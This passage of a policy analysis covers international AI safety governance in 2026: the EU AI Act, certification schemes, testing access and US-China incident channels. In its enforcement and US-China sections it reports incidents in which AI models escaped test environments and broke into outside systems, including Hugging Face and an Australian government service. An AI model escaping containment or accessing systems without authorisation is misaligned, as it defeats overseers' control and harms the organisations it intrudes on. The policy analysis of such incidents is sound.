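The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has tried to measure how ready governments are to work together in this way. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, grades 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Researchers at two Beijing institutions wrote most of it, and one co-leader was from the University of Cambridge.

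The grades run from S, the highest, to D, and the study treats the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach that level for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) reach it on the single indicator that covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The share is also below 30% for warning other countries about risks and holding joint exercises, and it is about a quarter (six countries) for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

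The certification figure is based partly on membership of the IAF and ILAC accreditation arrangements, and partly on items covering joint investigations, cross-border complaints and decisions about foreign providers. Most large economies already belong to the accreditation arrangements, so the low share probably reflects the other items. The study does not report how many countries would accept a foreign certificate for an AI model, and that number is probably much smaller.

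The incident figure is firmer but also has limits. The researchers counted only rules that mention AI, so a country that requires companies to report every serious cyberattack gets no credit for that. They counted a measure as absent if they found no public evidence of it, which penalises governments that publish little. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single European rule can raise three countries' grades.

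The World Internet Conference recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and running joint tests, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of the results. The experiment by Singapore and South Korea supports that order. For incidents, the conference suggests common reporting fields and emergency contacts in each country. These should be easier to agree on than mutual recognition, since a government can warn others about an escaped agent without accepting their judgment of any model.

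### A risk file that regulators' software can read

Wasi and colleagues propose a more technical form of interoperability. Each AI system would come with a manifest, a file with fixed fields that software can read. The manifest would identify the model and its purpose, describe its training data, and report its test results, known limits and status under frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. In their example, the manifest for a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first includes a fairness score, the carbon emissions from training and a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children. Regulators in different countries would read the same file and apply their own thresholds.

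The model for AI manifests is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty because an American executive order and later purchasing rules required government suppliers to provide it. Governments could promote AI manifests the same way, by refusing to buy systems without one.

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a manifest since the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data, identified by a digital fingerprint in the manifest. Certifiers would also spot-check models in use and withdraw a certificate if a model's behaviour moved away from the certified results.

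The proposal fits hospital software better than frontier models. It develops detailed measures only for bias, energy use and the origin of the data, while dangerous capabilities would fall under general fields for security and misuse. A frontier version would need results from tests on topics such as pathogens and hacking. Auditors could repeat those tests only if they could see the questions, which governments may want to keep secret.

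Critics also object that standards go out of date. In response, Wasi and colleagues propose major versions every few years, with optional modules in between. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the modules would have to contain nearly all the requirements that matter for those models.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each government's laws and regulators met them. Each government would still license and inspect its own developers. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified jurisdictions, and might also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised AI chips.

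The proposal draws on existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls on money laundering, and banks in those jurisdictions then find it harder to do business abroad. In both cases international officials examine the supervisors who oversee the companies.

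This division of labour would let rival governments take part without handing foreign officials a model or a secret test, because international inspectors would look at laws, budgets and inspection records instead. No developer would pay the inspectors. All of a country's exporters would lose market access if its regulator were weak, so even companies that make no AI would have a reason to want a good one.

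The import ban is the least practical part. So many goods and services now involve AI at some stage that customs officers could not tell which to stop, and a ban on all of them would amount to an embargo. The Financial Action Task Force can put pressure on small economies because the largest financial centres back it. But in frontier AI, the jurisdictions that most need scrutiny are the United States and China, and few governments could afford to ban imports from either, so the new organisation would be under heavy pressure to certify both, whatever it found.

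Jurisdictional certification also shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. It assesses procedures, in this case a government's, so a well-staffed regulator with good laws can still approve a dangerous model if its tests are poor.

### Washington's request to withhold models from Britain

Shared testing requires access to the models, which the United States can easily interrupt. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it.

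A senior American official told Politico that the policy was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and explained it by saying, "Because they're American companies." Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the administration was weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models after a series of incidents. The concern was reasonable, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is most dangerous before defenders have had time to fix those flaws.

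Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models, so the request to the two developers extended an existing practice to a foreign government.

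The administration had not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so British officials had no public timetable to cite if a review took too long.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the White House. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

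The interruption was short, as far as is publicly known, but Britain was about as well placed as any foreign government to get access to the models. It is a close American ally, it coordinates the network to which the American institute belongs, and its own institute is one of the best funded in the world. Even so, it had no right to test the models. The reversal restored the developers' freedom to share them, which the White House could restrict again with another request. While Mythos 5.1 was withheld, any government that relied on British tests instead of its own would have had no results for that model.

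A written agreement could have met the American concern without stopping the British tests indefinitely. The executive order of June 2026 already provides for up to 30 days of early federal access. An agreement could let partner institutes begin testing when that period ended, so that American defenders would go first and the partners would know when they could start. Britain might well accept such terms, but the United States would be much less likely to offer them to China.

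## Equivalence and market access for frontier AI

Britain's institute could test American models only as long as the developers and the White House agreed. The EU has more power because a developer that wants European customers must obey the AI Act, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. An adequacy system for AI would use that power to apply an EU standard to every developer that sells in Europe, and would make access easier for developers from countries whose rules the EU found essentially equivalent to its own.

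The EU has taken the first two steps but not the third, which would probably matter less for AI than it does for privacy. The GDPR forbids companies to send personal data abroad without a legal basis, so an adequacy decision removes an obstacle. The AI Act lets any developer in the world sell in Europe if it meets the Act's requirements, so an equivalence finding would only save it some duplicate work. That is a small benefit for a company with billions in revenue, and a weak reason for its home government to change the law.

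The EU itself might gain more, because a regulator in the United States or China could supervise what developers do inside their own laboratories, where the Commission has little influence. The EU could offer equivalence findings to governments that gave a regulator this power. There is a precedent in privacy law, where South Korea made its regulator independent after a lack of independence had held up its adequacy talks with the EU. But the reward would have to be more than reduced paperwork. The EU could, for example, keep models from unsupervised laboratories off its market, though it would risk losing some of the best ones.

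### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A foreign developer must first appoint a representative in the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Ireland's regulator could fine TikTok through its Irish subsidiary. For a developer with no EU subsidiary, a representative gives the Commission someone to contact, but the representative is unlikely to have the assets to pay a large fine.

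The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General FAQ* includes access through downloads, cloud services and programming interfaces, as well as a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The EU AI Act would therefore probably cover a developer's strongest model if the developer kept it private but used it to run a service for European customers. If the developer used the model only to design a successor, it could argue that no product depended on the model yet.

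Under the Act's rule on foreign assessors, the European Commission's *Article 39*, a testing body from outside the EU can also work as a "notified body", an approved independent assessor, if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the requirements for European assessors or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries* links the rule to the EU's commitments under the WTO treaty on product rules. The rule is a form of mutual recognition because it requires an agreement, and it covers the assessor's competence but not the quality of the foreign country's law.

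The rule on foreign assessors is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, and does not extend to general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the kinds of system that assessors can apply to cover, including systems built on general-purpose models and agentic AI. A foreign assessor could therefore one day certify a medical device that runs on a frontier model, but nobody would certify the model itself.

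The July amendment also introduced a form of equivalence, but only between EU laws. The Commission can limit some high-risk duties where another EU product law protects health, safety or rights at least as well, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The same test could work for foreign law with few changes. The Act also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU, if their country provides "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to the language of adequacy, but the exemption does not apply to developers.

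The chapter on general-purpose models contains no equivalence procedure, so the Commission cannot formally declare that American or South Korean law protects Europeans as well as the Act does. Informally, a developer that has not signed the Code of Practice could offer the safety framework it published for California as part of its evidence that it meets its duties, and the Commission would decide how much weight to give that framework. Even a signatory gets no legal presumption of compliance, and the July amendment removed the Commission's power to approve codes formally, because codes have "limited legal effect".

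### California's clause on federal rules

California's SB 53 has an equivalence procedure, but it covers only incident reports and only federal rules. According to the text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and California treats the developer as compliant as long as it does. The office must cancel the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the test.

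A developer that breaks the federal rule after making this declaration also breaks California's law. California accepts another government's rule but keeps the power to punish violations. Under an EU adequacy decision, by contrast, the foreign regulator does most of the enforcement. California's approach seems better suited to frontier AI, because a government that accepted a foreign rule could still act if the foreign regulator did not. It also gives voluntary standards some force, since federal guidance would become binding on any developer that chose to follow it.

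Under the clause, the federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose its own early warnings. There is also no obvious federal rule to designate, because the dated commitments under the White House Accord do not include incident reporting.

If the clause covered foreign rules, the EU's would almost qualify. No deadline in the Code is longer than California's 15 days, and the Code covers more kinds of harm. But California requires a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The EU's list of serious incidents, according to CSIS, includes only actual harm, disruption or breaches. The Code also has no equivalent of California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. A regulator comparing the rules one by one could therefore reject a regime that is stricter overall,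 which is a good reason to judge the system as a whole, as the Commission does in privacy.

### A hypothetical finding for California

Suppose the EU amended the AI Act to allow equivalence findings, and California asked for one. The GDPR lets the Commission assess a territory within a country, so assume the new procedure would too. Suppose also that the Commission applied the GDPR's test, which allows a jurisdiction to use different methods if they work in practice. The table compares California and China with the EU on the main elements.

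| Element | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus models the Commission designates | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Generative AI services offered to the public |
| Harms covered | Catastrophes, large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights | Catastrophes, plus loss of control that injures someone | Mostly forbidden content |
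| Developer's main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Assess security, file algorithms, label output |
| Officials' powers | Demand documents, test models, withdraw them | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Review before launch, inspect, suspend |
| Independent review | EU courts | State and federal courts | Courts under Communist Party leadership |
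| Element that fails | | Officials' powers | Harms covered and independent review |

California would do reasonably well on developers' duties. CSIS found the same four basic measures in SB 53 and the Code, and a company that follows a good framework does much the same work under both. SB 53's narrower scope need not prevent an equivalence finding. The EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers only commercial organisations, and an AI finding could likewise cover only the developers that SB 53 fully binds. Developers that relied on the finding could also agree to assess the risks of manipulation and rights violations, much as Japanese companies follow extra rules for European data.

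The finding would fail on enforcement. No Californian official can test a model or stop its release, even if the developer has told the state that the model is dangerous. California could argue that lawsuits, public frameworks and whistleblower protection achieve the same result. These measures help officials find out about a problem, but the main penalty comes after a violation and is small for a large developer. An EU fine on a company with $20 billion in turnover could be 600 times as high.

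The Commission would also want evidence that the law works. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, which would provide some. Evidence of how well developers test their models matters more, since SB 53 mostly holds them to their own frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The index predates SB 53, so it cannot show whether the law has improved testing.

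California also cannot make promises on behalf of the federal government. The Commission would be relying on a law that the Trump administration wants to override. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding to states with burdensome rules and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state laws interfere with its work. Washington can also use export controls to block foreigners' access to a model, as it did in June 2026. A developer could not fix these problems by complying more carefully, which was also true of the problems that ended Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

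A narrower equivalence finding would be more realistic. The Commission could accept a Californian framework and incident report in place of the European versions but keep its own power to test and withdraw models. The finding would then not cover testing and withdrawal, the weakest part of California's regime. Illinois's compulsory audits will bring it closer to the EU's standard from 2028, but its officials cannot test models either.

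### A hypothetical finding for China

China would pass the part of an equivalence assessment that California fails, because Chinese officials can review a service before launch, inspect it and suspend it. China's main weakness is that its compulsory tests mostly cover forbidden content. It could close much of this gap without changing its regulator's powers if it made the safety standards it announced in November 2026 binding and included tests for dangerous capabilities in them.

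China would find it much harder to satisfy the EU on rights. Its internet regulator enforces political censorship, and the AI Act counts violations of fundamental rights among the risks that developers must reduce. A developer could therefore comply fully with Chinese law and still fall short of EU requirements. The Commission would also want China to have courts that can rule against the government, and would want confidence that Chinese officials would tell it about a dangerous flaw in a leading Chinese model.

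It is debatable whether an equivalence test for AI should include all of this. Privacy law needs an independent regulator partly because the state itself may misuse people's data. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to want strict supervision of AI when an accident could spread across borders. The EU's AI Office is also part of the Commission, which both promotes and regulates European industry, so the EU could hardly demand more independence from others than its own regulator has.

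China might therefore pass a test limited to catastrophic risk, but it would almost certainly fail the full privacy-style test. The full test would protect the EU's principles, but it would leave out one of the two countries where most frontier development takes place. A favourable finding under the narrow test could look like approval of Chinese censorship, so the Commission would probably have to state that the finding covered only accidents and weapons, and keep the rest of the Act in force for Chinese models.

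### How far the EU's rules have spread

Companies have mostly accepted the Code of Practice. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. The signatures show that the European market gives American companies a reason to cooperate. They are weaker evidence that the EU changed what those companies do, because a 2025 University of Oxford study cited by CSIS found that published company frameworks already matched much of the Code.

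Some governments have passed or drafted AI laws that resemble the Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the AI law that Vietnam passed in December 2025 both put heavier duties on riskier systems, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. But South Korea chose the American computing threshold for large models, and Japan's law sets no fines. As with privacy laws, and for the same reason, resemblance is weak evidence of EU influence. None of these governments could win an equivalence finding by changing its law, so AI has no counterpart to Japan's supplementary privacy rules.

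US policy has also influenced EU rules. CSIS traces the idea of a computing threshold for frontier models to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which EU negotiators used as a benchmark while drafting their own rules. According to CSIS, member state governments were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers. The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 went further than anything the EU considered.

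The EU has since softened parts of the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support their training. The July 2026 amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 and for high-risk products such as medical devices to August 2028. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was costing more than expected. Because of the delay, South Korea's rules on high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the comparable European ones, though without fines at first.

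The same amendment made the Act stricter in places. It banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It kept the duties on frontier developers. The softening therefore weakens the EU's reputation for keeping to its timetable, but gives little indication of its resolve on frontier models.

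Washington has pressed the EU to go further. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the delays, because European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect on schedule in August 2026.

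Companies can also pressure the EU by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about privacy law, but a frontier developer could respond to the AI Act the same way. Market access can align other countries' rules only if companies would rather comply than leave.

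### The first enforcement test

The Commission's first major test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models run in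 environments they cannot escape.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, so neither company was under formal investigation yet.

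The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for testing before release. The exemption does not cover real-world tests, which the Act defines as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose. Breaking into another company was presumably not the purpose of either test, which helps the developers. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The text gives the Commission some support, because developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The developers could reply that this duty begins only when the model is on the market.

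Much may therefore depend on whether the developer was testing a model that it already sold in Europe. If so, it would have difficulty invoking the exemption for testing before release. If the model was new, the Commission would be asking the courts to extend the Act to such testing.

If the Commission wins, the EU would have some control over testing in San Francisco without help from American regulators, so an equivalence finding would be less useful to it. If the Commission loses, that would confirm that market access gives the EU little power over the stage at which these accidents happened, and the EU would need foreign governments to supervise it. The Commission could also find a breach and settle for changes to how the companies contain their models, which might do more for safety than a fine.

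If the Commission did impose a fine, it would be in a better position than Ireland's privacy regulator, because a challenge in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend payment, whereas an appeal in Ireland does. In practice, companies often provide a bank guarantee until the case ends.

### The call from 21 countries

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister, the president and prime minister of Finland, and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

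The statement calls for mandatory testing by developers before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It asks members of the United Nations to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

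These demands go beyond the EU's own rules in some respects. The Code lets signatories do without outside evaluators in some cases, and the Act creates no international body. Under the statement's proposal, countries would agree on standards together instead of asking Brussels to approve their laws, as they do under the adequacy model. Countries such as Canada and Singapore may find this easier to support. It is also closer to the clubs of like-minded countries that Lancieri expected competition over AI to encourage, although Lancieri thought differing interests would hold back harmonization.

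The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since most frontier developers are based there. France's absence shows that the Commission's signature does not commit every member state to a new international body, though the AI Act still binds France. At least four of the ten members of the international testing network did not sign.

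Most of the signatories are customers of frontier developers, but together they are a larger market than the EU alone. If they all made independent testing a condition of sale, a developer would have more to lose by refusing. The statement does not commit them to this, and any government that acted first would risk losing access to new models while its neighbours kept theirs. Britain may try a different route. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

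## Coordination between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the 21 countries' statement, although most of the laboratories it concerns are in those two countries. Each government treats the other as a security threat, so a safety arrangement between them would have to work while each suspected the other of spying and hacking. Privacy regulation is a discouraging precedent, because certification and adequacy decisions have both existed for more than a decade and neither has connected China with the United States or the EU.

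### China's place in data-transfer schemes

China was a member of APEC when the group's leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) in 2011, but it never joined the scheme. Joining became harder in 2022, when the participating economies founded the separate Global CBPR Forum, where the United States could block a Chinese application. The move also freed the scheme from APEC's consensus rule, which China could have used to block changes.

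A certificate would be of little help to a Chinese company. Since April 2025, a US Department of Justice rule has banned or restricted transfers of sensitive personal data in bulk, such as health and location records, to companies and people tied to China or five other countries. The US government worries that the Chinese government could demand the data, which a company's privacy promise can't prevent. The same problem is an obstacle to an EU adequacy decision for China.

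China has its own certification for sending personal data abroad. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, a company normally has to pass a government security assessment, file a standard contract with the regulator, or get a certificate from an approved Chinese body before exporting such data. The detailed rules for certificates took effect on 1 January 2026. Certificates are open to companies that export ordinary data on 100,000 to a million people a year, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000. Larger exports require the security assessment. A certificate lasts three years, and the certifier must consider whether the destination country's laws put the data at risk.

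China's certification system resembles the CBPR in that an outside certifier examines a company, but a Chinese certificate only meets China's own legal requirements for sending data abroad. However, the law directs the state to promote mutual recognition of privacy rules and standards with other countries, so China could one day link its certificate to a foreign one. Its talks with the EU, which began in 2024, cover non-personal data that European companies in China want to send home.

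Businesses have adapted to differing data-transfer rules by using one set of paperwork for data leaving China and another for data leaving Europe, which is expensive but keeps the data moving. Separate AI safety rules are a bigger problem, because neither the United States nor China can keep out the effects of an AI accident in the other country.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and have agreed on somewhat more.

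At their second meeting, in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments confirmed this in separate statements, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

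The United States and China use different names for the subject of their talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but most researchers use it to mean AI far beyond human ability. A reader who assumed the researchers' meaning could conclude that the incident channel covers no existing model.

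On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Such an exchange would be the most useful step for frontier safety, but so far it is an American hope, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list it.

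The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the rule first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category. This is an American account of the agreement, and neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Each side could hardly check the other's compliance, since a missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer.

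BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". That would be a change for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen does not mention testing practices. The dialogue's next session was due in November, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

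### What the channel leaves undefined

As of mid-November, the public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel, which incidents qualified, or what either government should do after an alert. Earlier agreements between distrustful governments settled at least some of these points. The table compares the AI channel with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents, and with the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

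| | US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety in another country | Undefined |
| Who sends and receives it | Mainly the leaders' hotline, set up in 1963 | Named contact points, reachable at all times | Unannounced |
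| What happens next | The weapon's owner must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it | The country answers questions as far as it reasonably can | Undefined |

Neither nuclear agreement required one government to trust the other's regulator. Each government decides for itself whether it has had an accident, but the text specifies which events count.

Christopher LaRoche made a similar point about AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary by EconoTimes. He argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. This could easily happen. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no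 evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, could accept that explanation. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, officials in Beijing would probably have asked first whether an American intelligence agency was behind it.

A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Technical staff on a permanent duty roster might answer more reliably than ministers, because answering would not be a political gesture. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

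The channel also depends on domestic reporting rules, because a government can only pass on what it has heard. Under current rules, an American or Chinese developer whose agent broke into a company in the other country might not have to report the break-in to its own government. Either government could therefore receive an urgent question about an incident it knew nothing about, and its honest denial would look like a lie to the other government.

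### What APEC's leaders said about AI

APEC is one of the few bodies in which the United States and China discuss technology and trade together. Its *Shenzhen Outlook* declaration, published on 19 November (APEC, 2026), reaffirms that the forum works by voluntary, non-binding and consensus principles. The declaration's section on innovation mentions AI by name only in the title of the APEC AI Initiative, a plan for 2026 to 2030. The initiative opens with APEC's view of AI's potential for innovation, productivity and growth.

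The *Shenzhen Outlook* comes closest to discussing safety where it encourages members to address data breaches, online scams and the "deliberate misuse" of emerging technologies. That wording leaves out accidents, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment. The leaders also promised more cooperation on standards and conformity assessment, but as part of general trade policy, without linking it to AI models.

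The declaration says members will keep cooperating on data flows and privacy, but that passage does not mention the CBPR. In a consensus body, the text can hardly go beyond what the most reluctant member accepts, and here that could have been either the United States or China.

Lower-level officials were slightly more specific than the leaders. In July, an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu called for cooperation in four areas, of which APEC (2026) lists secure development first. APEC could therefore host technical work on a shared vocabulary without a treaty. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia, which all belong to the international network of testing institutes, which China is not part of.

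### Controls that separate the two countries

While arranging their dialogue, both governments were also restricting what the other could obtain. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

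China's commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, which would itself be a safety measure, but they could also make foreign testing harder. An outside institute could question a restricted Chinese model through its programming interface, but the developer would see the questions. Testers who want to keep their questions about pathogens secret need to run the model on their own servers, which would probably count as an overseas deployment that needs a licence. The United States has also made shared testing difficult by asking developers to withhold new models even from Britain.

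Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so the administration sees the lead as a safety measure.

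If chip controls slow frontier AI development in China, they may delay some accidents there, but they also give Chinese officials a strong reason to stay silent about the accidents that do happen. A report that an agent escaped and broke into a bank would show how good the agent is at hacking, which the US government could cite as grounds for further controls. American officials would likewise worry about revealing to China what their best models can do. Each government is therefore more likely to report an incident if the notice can leave out the model's name and capabilities.

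In November, the Financial Times reported that the United States had also agreed with eight other governments to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (summarised in EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). Such a pact is easier to reach than one with China because its members share a concern and none has to rely on a rival. But it protects technology from China and does not address accidents in Chinese or American laboratories.

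### Whether the powers agree on catastrophic risks

Some observers think the United States and China agree on the deadliest AI risks despite their rivalry. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes this case, drawing on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It names four dangers that recur in official documents: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds that governments are settling on a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations for the most powerful models, testing before release, and incident reporting, for which it recommends a deadline of about 72 hours.

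The documents overlap, but they differ greatly in authority. The Chinese evidence includes guidance from the standards committee TC260 and a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, while China's compulsory tests still mostly cover forbidden content. The American evidence includes a discussion draft of a federal bill and a voluntary early-access scheme. GCSP counts the G42 framework for the United Arab Emirates, but G42 is a company. The threshold isn't universal either, since the EU's is ten times lower.

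The agreement is also stronger on some dangers than on others. It is strongest on biological weapons, because an engineered disease could spread to both countries and neither wants terrorists to have one. In May, Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Both governments fear cyberattacks, but each suspects the other of being the attacker, so they have no common opponent. Agreement is weaker still on manipulation, because Chinese rules treat a good deal of ordinary political speech as harmful and American law protects it.

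GCSP calls loss of control the most debated of the four risks, although it should be the easiest to agree on, since no government wants a system that disobeys it. A government that doubts the danger will not slow its own developers to reduce it, especially if it expects the other country not to slow down. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

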